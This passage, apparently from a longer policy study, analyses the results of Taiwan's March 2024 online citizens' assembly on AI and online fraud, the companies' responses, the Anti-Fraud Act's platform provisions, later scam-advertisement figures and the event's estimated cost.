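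The ministry wrote that attitudes became cautious rather than extreme. That fits the figures, and might have happened because people read the case against proposals they had thought little about. Chance could explain some of the smaller falls but is unlikely to explain 14 out of 15. Participants could also have become warier of giving high numbers, whatever the question. A control group would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

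The one increase, a 2.6-point rise in support for detecting AI-made content, is hard to interpret because support for detecting it and telling viewers about it fell by 4.4 points. Participants may have come to doubt the labels rather than the detection, perhaps because a wrong label can discredit a genuine post. But the two statements are so similar that the difference may mean nothing.

### What "85 per cent" leaves out

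According to the ministry's summary, 85 per cent of citizens thought large platforms should strengthen self-regulation and take primary responsibility for information integrity. Liu shortened this to about 85 per cent support for stronger self-regulation. But the statement participants rated, as worded in the ministry's report, is about primary responsibility and does not mention self-regulation. A person could agree that platforms are mainly responsible and still want the state to force them to act.

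Slightly more participants, 86.2 per cent, agreed that the government should bear primary responsibility. Since the two shares add up to 171.5 per cent, at least 71.5 per cent of participants agreed with both statements. Taken literally, the statements conflict, because only one party can have primary responsibility. Most participants probably meant that both parties should do a great deal.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab framed the event's first topic as a choice between stronger self-regulation and stronger government supervision. But participants rated each option separately and never had to choose between them, so the event did not settle which was preferable. The organisers could have asked participants to choose. They could still use the original answers to count how many rated one option higher than the other.

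The other proposals have the same weakness. Each was for further action, and none required participants to weigh a benefit against a drawback such as higher prices or wrongly deleted posts. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which raises support for every proposal when all of them are for more action. By the end, 16 of the 17 proposals had at least 75 per cent support, so 85 per cent support for one does not show that participants considered it a special priority.

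### Why support for disclosing algorithms may have fallen

The drop in support for disclosing algorithms was about three times as large as the next largest drop. In a group of 436, that is a net loss of about 120 supporters. The ministry did not explain the drop, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

Participants may have learned that disclosure has drawbacks. The statement covered algorithms for analysing content, and a fraudster who knows exactly how a platform detects fake videos can make one that evades detection. Companies also argue that their algorithms are trade secrets. Few people would think of either objection when they first read the word "transparently", but both are likely to come up in a group that includes people from the industry, or in a manual that gives arguments for and against.

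Participants may also have still wanted transparency, but from the bodies that examine platforms rather than through access to the algorithms. Most people cannot judge a platform by reading its algorithms, but a public body can test the platform and publish the result. The ministry's summary of the discussions reports interest in evaluation systems, trust ratings and public criteria for audits, which would fit this explanation.

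The digital practitioners, who might have sympathised with the companies, cannot account for the whole fall. Even if all 104 had moved from support to neutrality or opposition, total support would have dropped by only 24 points. They were also in separate groups, so they are less likely to have persuaded the general citizens.

The reported change could also be a mistake. The ministry's report has other figures that cannot be right, and this change is so far out of line with the rest that it is worth checking against the original answers.

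If the figure is correct, it is the best sign that the discussion made a difference. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Truth Matters* reports a 2024 national survey in which 88.22 per cent of respondents wanted regulations requiring social media to be transparent about their algorithms. Support among the participants began close to that, at 83.1 per cent, and ended far below it. The comparison is rough, because the wording differed and the survey may have offered no neutral answer. Still, it suggests that public support for disclosure is broad but not firm, and a legislator who relied on the ordinary survey would have missed this.

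### Knowledge, trust and views of AI

The average score in the knowledge quiz rose from 3.48 to 3.97 correct answers, a modest gain for an afternoon with a manual, two videos and a panel of experts. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs did not say how many questions the quiz had, so it is unclear whether participants began by knowing most of the answers or very few. Taking the quiz the first time may also have raised later scores by making people pay more attention when the answers came up.

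By the end of the day, more participants thought that AI had good effects, and more also thought that it had bad effects. The organisers asked about the two separately.

| AI's effect on | Positive: after (%) | Change (points) | Negative: after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 76.5 | +9.3 | 34.9 | +18.8 |
| Work environment | 71.3 | +11.5 | 29.2 | +11.9 |
| Personal life | 72.2 | +14.6 | 28.8 | +11.9 |

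The results are compatible because some participants saw both benefits and negative effects. For daily life, the two final shares add up to 111.4 per cent, so at least 11.4 per cent of participants saw both. The introductory videos had also described both. The share who saw negative effects on daily life more than doubled from 16.1 per cent, but more than twice as many people still saw benefits.

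Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2 per cent, trust in scholars and experts by 9.8 points to 71.2 per cent, and trust in people in participants' own communities by 8.2 points to 48.4 per cent. Because all three rose by similar amounts, the ministry's gain seems to reflect general goodwill after an enjoyable event rather than a judgement of its record. Participants also knew that the ministry was behind the event and may have answered politely.

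Although trust rose, support for heavy fines fell by 4.4 points and support for suspending AI systems by 6.9. More than 80 per cent still backed giving the ministry each of these powers. The ministry could reasonably conclude that these volunteers would accept stricter rules, though they were more willing to do so before the discussion.

Participants also came to see their own opinions as more important. The share who considered their opinion important in their community rose by 17.3 points to 60.8 per cent, and the share who considered it important on social media rose by 12 points to 55.9 per cent. These are among the largest increases in the survey, and they support the common argument that deliberation gives people confidence as citizens. The ministry reported no later survey, so it is unknown whether this confidence, or the trust, lasted beyond the day.

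The organisers asked participants how far their attitudes to AI issues had changed, and the average answer was 6.22 out of 10. This was the lowest of the published ratings of the event, and it is consistent with the small changes in opinion on most of the proposals.

### Who wrote the three points of consensus

According to 潘's report for the Central News Agency, the three points of consensus were the experts' summary, not a count of the survey answers. If the experts wrote it during the plenary, they could not have seen the answers to the closing questionnaire, which participants filled in afterwards.

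The first point was that the government should invite the public to help shape AI regulation and should set penalties and ways to enforce them. The second was that platforms should analyse content that is hard to tell from the truth, and either select reliable information or provide a trustworthy way to check and certify it. The third was that platforms' ability to manage information and protect their systems should be tested, so that people could choose ones they trust. 潘's report presents the second point as a view the public generally held and the third as a suggestion from the experts.

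The third point changed in translation. In the English press release from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, it covers platforms managing, identifying and securing information. It omits testing the platforms, although testing was the part closest to the work of the ministry's own evaluation centre.

The survey only loosely supports the three points. Large majorities wanted fines and better detection of AI-made content. But the statement about the evaluation centre was about testing language models, not platforms. The statement closest to the call for public participation was about a citizens' group to oversee fact-checking, and it had less support than most. The "consensus" was the experts' impression of what they had heard, which may well have been accurate.

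Tang presented the points to AI companies on 17 April 2024, in the meeting recorded by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang turned the point about public participation into a plan for at least two assemblies a year, and added "for example, through digital signature mechanisms" to the point about verification. A digital signature is a code, created with a secret key, that lets others check who approved a document or an advertisement. Neither the press release nor 潘's report had mentioned signatures.

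For the discussion with the companies, Tang chose three demands that the minister said had overwhelming support. The demands were that companies mark generative AI clearly and cite its sources, suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and add signatures or watermarks to AI-made images and video. Tang's description was fair, since between 86.9 and 90.1 per cent of participants backed closely matching survey proposals, although support for each had been a little higher before they deliberated.

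### Signed advertisements, liability and throttling

In later accounts, Tang credits the assembly with a different list of measures. Tang wrote on a personal website in 2026 that three emerged: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound of real people), and throttling, or deliberately slowing, connections to services that do not comply. Tang added that 85 per cent of the assembly agreed.

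In different speeches, Tang has traced each measure to a particular group of participants. One group wanted social media to label every advertisement "probably scam" unless someone had signed it. Another thought Facebook would simply pay its fines, so it should bear the whole loss when an unsigned advertisement cost someone $7 million. A third noticed that TikTok had no office in Taiwan and could ignore the rules. In one version Tang gave, this group proposed slowing TikTok by 1 per cent for each day it didn't comply.

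Accounts differ on what the assembly wanted. According to the website, unsigned advertisements could still run but would carry a warning. In a 2025 speech, however, Tang said the "main recommendation" was that advertisements must carry a signature. In another account, Tang says most participants wanted signatures on all political advertisements. Tang adds that the organisers read a list of measures back to participants in the middle of the conversation, a step missing from the ministry's description of the day.

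None of the 17 proposals in the survey concerns advertisements, compensation for victims or slower connections, so the 85 per cent figure cannot measure support for these ideas. It matches the results for platforms' primary responsibility and for heavy fines, and Tang seems to have taken it from those results and applied it to the new list. Tang has also said that more than 85 per cent found the measures proportionate, regardless of age, home region, sex or occupation. The ministry published no such breakdown, and only about ten participants came from the east of Taiwan, too few for a meaningful percentage.

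Groups could also have raised ideas that were not on the survey questionnaire. The ministry's report summarises the discussions at some length, but it mentions advertisements only in connection with the government's draft anti-fraud law. The discussions did touch on the problems that Tang's three measures would address.

The closest match for signatures is a remark that the citizens leaned towards giving every user a unique, anonymous digital identity. This could stop one person from posing as thousands, which is one purpose of signed advertisements. But it would apply to all users and hide their names, whereas a signature shows who placed the advertisement.

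Four days after the event, in *Conversation with Stanford graduate students* (2024), Tang said that participants generally favoured digital signatures and more oversight of large platforms, specifically where people use money to gain influence. Tang said this long before the law passed and had little reason to invent it, so at least some groups probably discussed signed advertisements and liked the idea.

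The ministry was already considering signatures for advertisements before the event, so the participants did not originate the idea. In the same conversation with the students, Tang described a detailed plan in which anyone who paid to boost a post would count as an advertiser, and said the ministry had already discussed signatures with Meta, Google and the messaging company Line. In another Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, from shortly before the ministry took charge of online advertising in April 2024, Tang said it would extend signatures from political advertisements to all advertisements that year, and did not credit the public with the idea there.

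There is weaker evidence linking liability to the groups. They asked whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. That is the same worry as in the story of the room where people expected Facebook to pay and carry on, but it is not a proposal to compensate victims. The idea is also probably older than the event. In an undated speech that seems to be from before April 2024, based on its place in the archive, Tang described signatures for investment advertisements and said that Facebook was now liable for a victim's loss if it left up a scam that officials had reported. Tang did not mention an assembly in the speech.

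The closest item to throttling is a question about how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies. When Tang spoke to the Stanford students about TikTok's lack of a local office, Tang's remedy was a duty to register one, presented as the ministry's own plan. Slowing connections does not appear in the official report, the press release, the meeting with the AI companies or the May 2024 summary by Timmy Lin, an official who worked on the event. Lin listed the three points the experts had drawn up: public involvement in AI policy, the detection of deceptive content and the evaluation of platforms.

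The platform's transcripts of the groups would be the best evidence, because they could confirm that someone suggested slowing TikTok down, and in which group. Tang has described the discussions as "all on the record", but the ministry does not appear to have published the transcripts. If only ideas that a whole table could live with went further, as Tang has said, each group would also have left a list of agreed ideas. The ministry's report mentions only the questions for the experts, not a list of this kind. In any case, a suggestion from one table of ten people would not show what the other 43 tables thought of it.

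## What companies and lawmakers did with the results

On 17 April 2024, 25 days after the event, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three weeks later the cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill, and Tang has since credited the participants with some of its measures.

### What the four companies answered

Tang's ministry had taken on oversight of large online advertising platforms that same week, which gave the companies a reason to listen. But Tang told them, "I'm not speaking as a regulator here", according to the transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The three requests covered labels and sources for AI output, suspensions for users who persistently deceive others, and signatures or watermarks on AI-made media. No company refused any of them, but the companies were already doing or had already announced nearly everything they offered.

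Google gave the most complete answer. In March, YouTube had introduced a tool for creators to disclose realistic content made or altered with AI, under a policy Google had announced the year before. Google also put invisible watermarks in images from its Imagen 2 model and had joined C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for recording how a file was made. On sources, it pointed to a feature of its Gemini chatbot that checks answers against the web.

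OpenAI attached C2PA records to images from its DALL·E model, though its representative, Teddy Lee, warned that a screenshot would not preserve the record. ChatGPT linked to its sources when it drew on current news. Meta was working with other companies on watermarks and on software to detect AI-made content, and one of Tang's officials had heard that its labels would start in May. Meta's chatbot identified itself as AI but was not available in Taiwan. Microsoft replied in writing, citing an earlier commitment to the White House, and saw a benefit in requiring labels "in important scenarios".

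The companies offered least on suspensions. Google's representative said that creators who repeatedly failed to disclose AI content might later have videos removed or lose their place in the programme that pays them. Tang asked when these penalties would start, and the representative promised to find out. The companies had 14 days to add to the transcript, but it contains no start date. Meta already limited the reach of pages that repeatedly posted content that fact-checkers had rated false, and it removed the worst offenders. It argued that content is deceptive only if the person posting it means harm, so using AI was not in itself a reason to act against an account. OpenAI and Microsoft referred to their terms of use.

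The Ministry of Digital Affairs fairly described all this as "established or upcoming practices". The companies made new offers only in response to a separate request to let the ministry's AI evaluation centre test their language models before release. OpenAI was willing to explore access through its existing programme for researchers. Meta pointed out that anyone could download and test its open models, and agreed to show the centre's standards to its product team before launching its chatbot in Taiwan. Google objected that submitting models could endanger privacy, security and trade secrets, but agreed to reconsider after Tang explained that the centre wanted to send prompts to the models, not to receive copies of them.

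In the conversation with British officials published by SayIt, Tang described the meeting as a quick round in which Microsoft had answered "no" and OpenAI had agreed. Both replies were milder in the transcript. Microsoft's representative thought the company was in no position to comment because it licensed its language models from others, and OpenAI's offer still needed approval from colleagues. According to the ministry's report to the legislature, *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2026), by the end of 2025 the centre had tested 90 products and models submitted by companies, and 77 open models it had chosen itself from large international developers. The report does not mention any early access to unreleased models from the four companies.

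The platforms were less accommodating about legal requirements. The Taipei Times reported that in May 2024 they told the deputy minister, Lin Yi-jing, that they had to follow the laws of their parent companies' countries and would need about a year to update their systems. Lin replied that they also had to follow Taiwan's laws if they did business there.

### What the Anti-Fraud Act requires of platforms

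The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, usually called the Anti-Fraud Act, took effect on 31 July 2024, the day the president promulgated it. The full text is in the Presidential Office's official gazette, *總統府公報 第 7734 號* (2024). Most of the Act's 58 articles concern banks, telecoms operators, other online businesses, prison sentences and help for victims. Articles 27 to 33 set out the duties of online advertising platforms above a size that the ministry decides.

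Platforms must verify the identity of whoever commissions an advertisement and whoever pays for it. The Act lets them use digital signatures, a rapid identity check or another equally secure method. Each advertisement must disclose that it is an advertisement, who commissioned and funded it, and whether it shows a person's image made with deepfake technology or AI. Platforms may shorten these details for verified advertisers who are not high-risk. They must also publish an annual report on their anti-fraud measures.

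Once a platform knows that an advertisement is fraudulent, it must remove it or restrict access to it, give the police the advertiser's details, and suspend the user who placed it. In September 2024 the ministry proposed a deadline of 24 hours after an official notice, according to the Taipei Times. Under Article 33, platforms must also restrict or remove any content that the police or another responsible agency report as suspected fraud. The article does not require a court order, so lawmakers accepted a quicker removal power for fraud than the one in the Digital Intermediary Services Act, which would have made officials go to court. That bill caused an outcry in 2022, and the communications regulator dropped it that year.

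A platform that breaks the rules on removal and suspension is jointly liable, with the advertiser and the funder, to anyone who lost money by believing the advertisement. Fraudsters tend to vanish, which leaves the platform as the only party a victim can realistically sue. The platform is liable only if it knew about the fraud and failed to act, whereas the group in Tang's account that wanted Facebook to bear a $7 million loss required only that the advertisement be unsigned.

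A platform that misses a removal deadline faces a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, rising to NT$100 million (about US$3 million) in serious cases. The same fines apply to a foreign company that has no office in Taiwan and ignores a warning to appoint a legal representative there. Fines for missing disclosures and unverified advertisers are NT$200,000 to NT$5 million, or up to NT$25 million in serious cases. The ministry can repeat the fines until the platform complies.

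The Act also contains a version of throttling. If a platform seriously fails to remove advertisements or suspend users, the ministry may convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to manage the platform's traffic, which in practice means slowing it down. If the platform still does not comply, the ministry may have it blocked. These powers did not take effect with the rest of the Act, because Article 58 let the cabinet set their start date.

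In September 2024 the ministry designated four foreign companies (Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE) and gave them until 31 October to name their representatives, according to Global Compliance News' *Taiwan new anti fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024). A January 2026 amendment changed the rules for banks and the penalties for fraudsters, but not the seven articles on platforms.

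### Did the assembly produce the law?

Tang told the British officials in May 2024 that "the three major suggestions" from the assembly were already in the draft. In a later speech, also published by SayIt, Tang said participants had discussed compulsory signatures, liability and throttling, and that the government had put the rules into effect in 2024. An assembly can influence a law by originating a measure, changing one that officials are already drafting, or making one easier for politicians to pass, and the evidence for each is different.

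The timeline below starts well before the text messages were sent. Its earliest dates come from Chung and Chin's *Cabinet touts NT$1.3bn to curb fraud* (Taipei Times, 2023) and the plan published by the cabinet, or Executive Yuan, *新世代打擊詐欺策略行動綱領 1.5 版* (2023). The dates of the bill come from the Taipei Times and the Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The cabinet announces an updated anti-fraud plan and NT$1.3 billion in extra funding |
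| 16 May 2023 | The legislature sets prison terms of up to seven years for fraud with computer-generated images or voices |
| 9 June 2023 | The cabinet approves version 1.5 of its anti-fraud plan |
| 2023 | A new law requires platforms to verify advertisers of financial products |
| 18 and 20 March 2024 | Tang publicly recommends digital signatures for advertisements |
| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
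| 17 April 2024 | Tang meets the four AI companies |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes it |
| 31 July 2024 | The president promulgates it, and most of it takes effect |

The cabinet (Executive Yuan) approved the bill only 47 days after the assembly. Tang cited this speed as an achievement of the method, but it also suggests that officials had started drafting before the assembly met. The Ministry of Justice wrote that it had drafted the Act and three related laws to carry out the government's anti-fraud plan. In *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (November 2024), the Executive Yuan credited the Interior Ministry and other agencies with the legislation.

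Tang's ministry was not among the four agencies that led the 2023 plan, and legislators had attacked it for this. In a demand quoted in the ministry's April 2024 report on fraud prevention, they complained that the plan mentioned the ministry only ten times, compared with 127 times for the Interior Ministry. They ordered Tang's ministry to report on its anti-fraud work every quarter. The ministry therefore had strong reasons to propose measures against scam advertisements, whatever the participants thought.

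#### Where the measures came from

The rules on verification and removal grew out of the 2023 law on financial advertisements. Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* describes a deadline of 24 hours after a police notice to remove suspected investment scams, with a fine of NT$120,000 for each breach. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Interaksyon's version of a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents, reports that Meta asked for more time to comply with the 2023 law and the regulators agreed. Months later the regulators were still dissatisfied, so in 2024 they extended verification from financial advertisers to all advertisers.

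Three days before the assembly met, Tang had already told reporters at the legislature that digital signatures could help detect advertisements with fake celebrity endorsements, Taiwan News reported. Liability was probably under discussion before the assembly too, since Tang's undated speech about it fits the period of the 2023 law better than that of the Anti-Fraud Act.

Of the three ideas, throttling is the most likely to have come from a participant. Tang did not mention it in earlier speeches on signatures and liability, and the Act's gradual move from slowing traffic to blocking it resembles the story of the group that wanted to slow TikTok a little more each day. But no record from the time links the idea to the assembly, and officials trying to pressure a company outside their reach could easily have thought of it themselves.

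#### Whether participants changed the bill

Showing that participants changed the bill would require comparing the draft from before 23 March with the one the cabinet approved on 9 May. Tang's remark to the British officials is weak evidence, because Tang did not name the three suggestions or any clause. The "three" could have been the experts' points of consensus or the requests to the companies, rather than the list Tang gave in later years.

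Two of the three requests to the companies have much narrower counterparts in the Act. Platforms must label AI-made images of people only in advertisements and suspend users only for fraud. The Act does not require chatbots to cite their sources, and it does not include the experts' proposal that the public help shape AI regulation.

The requirement to label deepfakes of people is the most plausible case of participants influencing the bill. Nearly 90 per cent of them wanted platforms to make users label AI-made content. In its summary of the company meeting, the ministry wrote that content with "personal images generated by deepfake technology or artificial intelligence" should carry a label, which is almost the wording of Article 31. The ministry may have carried the participants' view into the bill, or it may equally have taken the phrase from a draft it already had.

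#### Whether the numbers reassured lawmakers

Tang's more modest claim was that a representative group gave legislators and ministers "a certain confidence" that the public supported the measures. This could be true even if officials devised every measure, and advisory assemblies are meant to work this way. But legislators' actions and statements in 2024 suggest that most of them needed little reassurance.

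When Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nun, first appeared before the responsible committee in late May, members of both the ruling party and the opposition complained that the ministry was doing too little. One cited police data showing that annual fraud losses had doubled since 2019. Another pointed out that police had ordered platforms to remove more than 100,000 investment scams but the same advertisements had reappeared, and told Huang, "You have nothing to fear because justice is on your side." The Taipei Times' account of the session does not mention the assembly.

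Legislators from both sides then worked together in committee to increase the bill's penalties for large-scale fraud, according to the National Immigration Agency. They may also have raised the fines for platforms. In May the Taipei Times reported that the draft's maximum fine was NT$25 million, a quarter of the maximum in the Act, but the newspaper may have been describing only the lower scale of fines, which still has that maximum.

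The bill was also easier to support than the one the communications regulator had dropped in 2022. Critics had feared that officials would use the earlier bill against political speech, whereas few people wanted to defend fake investment advertisements. Tang acknowledged that legislators already understood the harm these advertisements caused. That helps to explain why the bill passed quickly, but it also means that the assembly's results were less needed to persuade legislators.

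The numbers may have mattered more within the government. Before 9 May, ministers had to decide whether to confront companies such as Meta and how severe the penalties should be. More than 80 per cent support for heavy fines would have been a useful argument for the ministry, but there is no public record of those discussions. A reference to the assembly in the bill's explanatory notes or the legislature's debates would be better evidence than Tang's recollection. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that the participants endorsed the general direction of a law the government was already preparing and may have added or strengthened some details.

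### What happened to scam advertisements

Tang has claimed that throughout 2025 there were "no deepfake scams anymore" on social media in Taiwan. Official figures show that these scams fell very sharply but did not disappear.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs has scanned advertising platforms for likely scams since December 2023. In its report to the legislature, the ministry compares the worst week on record with the average week by February 2026.

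| Type of advertisement | Highest weekly count | Average weekly count by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial investments | 77,484 | 237 |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 382 |

The ministry describes both changes as falls of 99 per cent. Comparing the worst week with an average exaggerates the change, but there would still be a fall from any reasonable baseline. The two averages still add up to about 32,000 suspicious advertisements a year. The ministry's figures also cannot show that deepfakes in particular have disappeared, because neither category counts deepfakes separately from other methods, such as impersonating a celebrity with an ordinary photograph.

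Other official figures are much higher. Between September 2024 and February 2026, the public reported 623,007 suspicious messages through the ministry's fraud portal. The people impersonated, or the responsible agencies, confirmed 301,440 of them as scams, which is more than 17,000 a month. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs published the platforms' own totals. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, an average of about 380,000 a month, although many of these may date from the early months. TikTok had removed 45,063 in the six months to March 2026 after reports from the authorities. TikTok's figure alone is nearly three times the total implied by the ministry's scans for all platforms, so the scans must miss many scam advertisements or count something narrower. The ministry also warned that fraudsters were using AI to mass-produce content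 and often switching accounts to avoid detection.

#### What else could explain the fall

The Act probably caused part of the fall. In Meta's own tests, as described by Reuters, verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in the places that required it, including Taiwan. That is substantial but far short of 99 per cent. The rest could have come from the ministry's scanning, the public portal, faster removal and better detection by the platforms.

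Some of the platforms' safeguards are older than the assembly. According to 劉玟妤's 2024 report for the financial news site 鉅亨網, Google began verifying financial advertisers in Taiwan in 2022, and LINE began looking for accounts involved in investment fraud in 2023. These measures alone cannot explain a sudden fall after the Act, but they show that the platforms were already under pressure to act.

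Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Meta's documents describe how its system showed advertisements blocked in Taiwan to users in other countries instead, so people abroad saw more scams and the company kept much of the revenue. Fraudsters may also have moved from advertisements to private messages within Taiwan. In 2026 the ministry asked platforms to add warnings to private messages, friend requests and suspicious links, which an advertising scan would not cover.

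The platforms may also have learned what regulators were counting. In Japan, Meta staff repeatedly searched the company's public advertising library for the terms they expected officials to use, and deleted the scams they found. Meta says this is not misleading because it removes the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library. Reuters does not list Taiwan among the places where Meta used the tactic, but the tactic could distort any count based on predictable searches. Independent researchers could avoid this problem by asking a random sample of users to share the advertisements they see.

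#### Losses and fines

Fewer scam advertisements do not necessarily mean that people lose less money. Fraud losses rose from NT$4.29 billion in 2019 to NT$8.94 billion in 2023, according to police figures cited in the legislature. Nearly four months after the Act took effect, the cabinet acknowledged that cases and losses were still rising, and described this as a painful stage in bringing fraud under control. The ministry's April 2026 report gives no national total for losses, so it cannot show how much money the fall in advertisements saved.

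Any later fall in losses would also have several possible causes, including anti-fraud measures mostly unrelated to advertising. The cabinet reported that between June 2023 and October 2024, bank staff stopped 18,087 suspected frauds worth NT$12.89 billion at the counter, and telecom operators blocked more than 12 million malicious texts.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs issued its first fine under the Act on 22 May 2025. It fined Meta NT$1 million because two Facebook advertisements did not disclose who had commissioned and funded them (Focus Taiwan, *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act*, 2025). Its English notice gives the fine as NT$50,000 per advertisement, but that is below the legal minimum of NT$200,000 and is probably a misprint for NT$500,000. Meta received four fines in 2025, totaling NT$18.5 million (about US$590,000).

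That is a trivial sum for Meta. Before the new rules, its staff had estimated that US$342 million of its annual advertising business in Taiwan came from ads that broke the company's own rules on false advertising or banned products. The threat of larger fines seems to have had more effect. Regulators had warned Meta that they could fine it US$180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and its staff calculated that the total would exceed all its profits in Taiwan. They concluded that leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

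## What the lottery cost, and whether it has been repeated

There appears to be no full public account of what the March 2024 event cost. A reasonable estimate is NT$3 million (about US$96,000), or a little over US$200 per participant. Most of that would have paid for people's working time, and a small part for the text messages.

### Adding up the bill

Liu's entry on Participedia names the bodies that commissioned the event but does not give the cost. It also classifies the funder as a non-governmental organisation, although Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and one of its agencies were among the commissioning bodies. The Industrial Technology Research Institute may have passed ministry money on to the university. That would explain the classification and mean that the university's fee was included in a larger contract and not listed separately.

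The price of a government text is also unclear. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, agencies have bought 111 messages through a joint procurement contract since 4 January 2024, and 30 agencies had ordered more than 6.9 million by early February. Commercial bulk texts in Taiwan cost roughly NT$1 each, so at that rate the 200,000 invitations would have cost about NT$200,000. Sending them took little technical work. Under the platform's current rules, an agency can type a message on a web page or upload a file, and it pays for software changes only if it connects its own systems.

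The lottery also used a platform whose first phase had cost NT$12 million. Agencies had sent about 104 million texts through it by the end of June 2025, according to the ministry's October 2025 report to the legislature. The set-up cost works out to about NT$0.12 per text, which makes the lottery's share about NT$23,000.

Tang has put the cost of Stanford's discussion platform at a couple of thousand US dollars. It is unclear whether that covered support from Stanford's staff, and it cannot have covered the years of work that went into the software.

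It is unclear whether participants received any money. Paying 447 people Taiwan's 2024 minimum wage of NT$183 an hour for four hours would have cost about NT$327,000.

The largest item is staff time. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *113年度施政績效報告*, its performance report for 2024, gives personnel spending of NT$725 million for 514 staff, or about NT$118,000 per person per month. The table also applies that rate to the university's team. The numbers of people and months are guesses based on the tasks: a briefing manual, two videos, two questionnaires, the selection of participants and the analysis.

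| Item | Estimate (NT$) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 texts | 200,000 | Assumed price of NT$1 each |
| Share of the 111 platform's set-up cost | 23,000 | NT$12 million spread over 104 million texts |
| Stanford's platform | 64,000 | Tang's rough figure, taken as US$2,000 |
| Participants' time | 327,000 | Four hours at the minimum wage, if anyone paid them |
| University team | 1,410,000 | Assumed: four people for three months |
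| Staff of the ministry and the institute | 1,060,000 | Assumed: three people for three months |
| Total | about 3,080,000 | |

The total would be about NT$1.8 million if the work took half as much staff time and about NT$5.6 million if it took twice as much, or roughly US$130 to US$390 per participant. Experts' fees and outside film-makers would add to these totals. The price of a text matters much less, since doubling it would raise the total by only 6 or 7 per cent.

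### How the price compares

In-person assemblies cost far more per member. The table gives round figures for three well-known ones, converted at approximate exchange rates, so it is reliable only for orders of magnitude.

| Event | Members | Meeting time | Total cost | Per member (US$) | Per member per day (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, March 2024 | 447 | Half a day | About US$96,000 (estimate) | 215 | 430 |
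| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 110 | Four weekends' worth | About £520,000 | 6,000 | 750 |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | 99 | Twelve weekends | Roughly €2 million | 22,000 | 900 |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven three-day sessions | About €5.4 million | 40,000 | 1,900 |

Taiwan's event was cheap mainly because it was short. The French convention cost more than 180 times as much per member as the estimate for Taiwan, but only between four and five times as much per day of each member's time. By that second measure, Climate Assembly UK cost less than twice as much as Taiwan's event, and given the uncertainty about staff time, the two may even have cost the same.

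The longer events also produced recommendations that members had helped to shape, not only ratings of prepared proposals. Some of the French money paid for independent oversight. *出席耶魯大學(Yale University) AI治理論壇(Governing【with】AI)* (何 and 薛, 2024) describes a guarantor who watched over the impartiality of the convention on the end of life. Scholars advised Taiwan's organisers on the briefing manual, but apparently nobody served as a guarantor.

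About three weeks before the March event, ministry officials 何 and 薛 attended two conferences at Yale University, one on citizens' assemblies and one on AI in government. Afterwards, they listed time, scale and cost among the problems that assemblies still had to solve. A half-day online event reduces all three problems.

Online survey panels are cheaper still. At an assumed US$5 per completed questionnaire, a company could ask 436 panel members the ministry's questions twice, with no discussion in between, for about US$4,400, or US$10 per person. This would have provided the control group that the March event lacked, at less than a twentieth of the event's estimated cost.

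### What the texts saved, and what the software saved

Texts are much cheaper than letters, but they bring far fewer replies. Each reply cost about NT$114 if the texts produced all 1,760 valid replies, or about NT$168 if they produced only the 1,187 that did not come from digital practitioners. If a letter cost NT$15 to print and post, each reply by post would cost about NT$165 at the Swiss response rate of 9.1 per cent, which is close to the higher estimate for texts.

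Taiwanese people might answer letters less often than the Swiss. If only 3 per cent replied, getting 1,760 replies by post would have cost about NT$880,000, which is NT$680,000 more than the texts. The texts therefore saved between almost nothing and a fifth of the event's cost. They did save time, because an agency can send 200,000 texts in a day and people who intend to reply usually do so quickly.

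The saving is clearer when compared with recruitment by telephone in France. Harris Interactive contacted about 255,000 people for the French climate convention. Even at one minute per contact, that would take 4,250 hours of work and cost nearly NT$780,000 at Taiwan's minimum wage.

Meeting online probably saved more money than inviting people by text did. About half of the participants lived in central or southern Taiwan. High-speed rail return tickets to Taipei for them alone would have cost about NT$500,000, and the organisers would have needed a venue with space for 44 separate discussions.

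Automated moderation saved the fees of 44 moderators, or NT$220,000 assuming NT$5,000 each for training and the afternoon's work. In the conversation published by SayIt, Tang said that the venue and the number of facilitators had often limited earlier events but did not limit this one. This is a stronger argument for automation than the savings, because finding 44 competent and neutral moderators for the same Saturday is hard whatever the fee.

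The saving grows with the size of the event. Most of the staff time goes into the manual, videos and questionnaires, which cost the same for 400 people as for 4,000. Each extra participant would have added about NT$1,200 (US$37) for 447 more texts and four hours' pay. An event ten times as large would have cost around US$56 per person, if Stanford had charged no more and people had replied at the same rate. With human moderators and train tickets, the cost per person would have stayed much higher.

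Tang has also claimed that analysis can take less time. In one speech, Tang said that human facilitators would usually need a week to combine the ideas from the rooms. Tang also told the British officials that senior researchers used to take about a month to find clusters of opinion in transcripts, and that Talk to the City could now do it automatically. But the ministry's staff did that work themselves for the anti-fraud law, so this time saving could only apply to future events.

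### What the low price rested on

The estimate leaves out things that Taiwan already had. Another country would have to build or pay for some of them.

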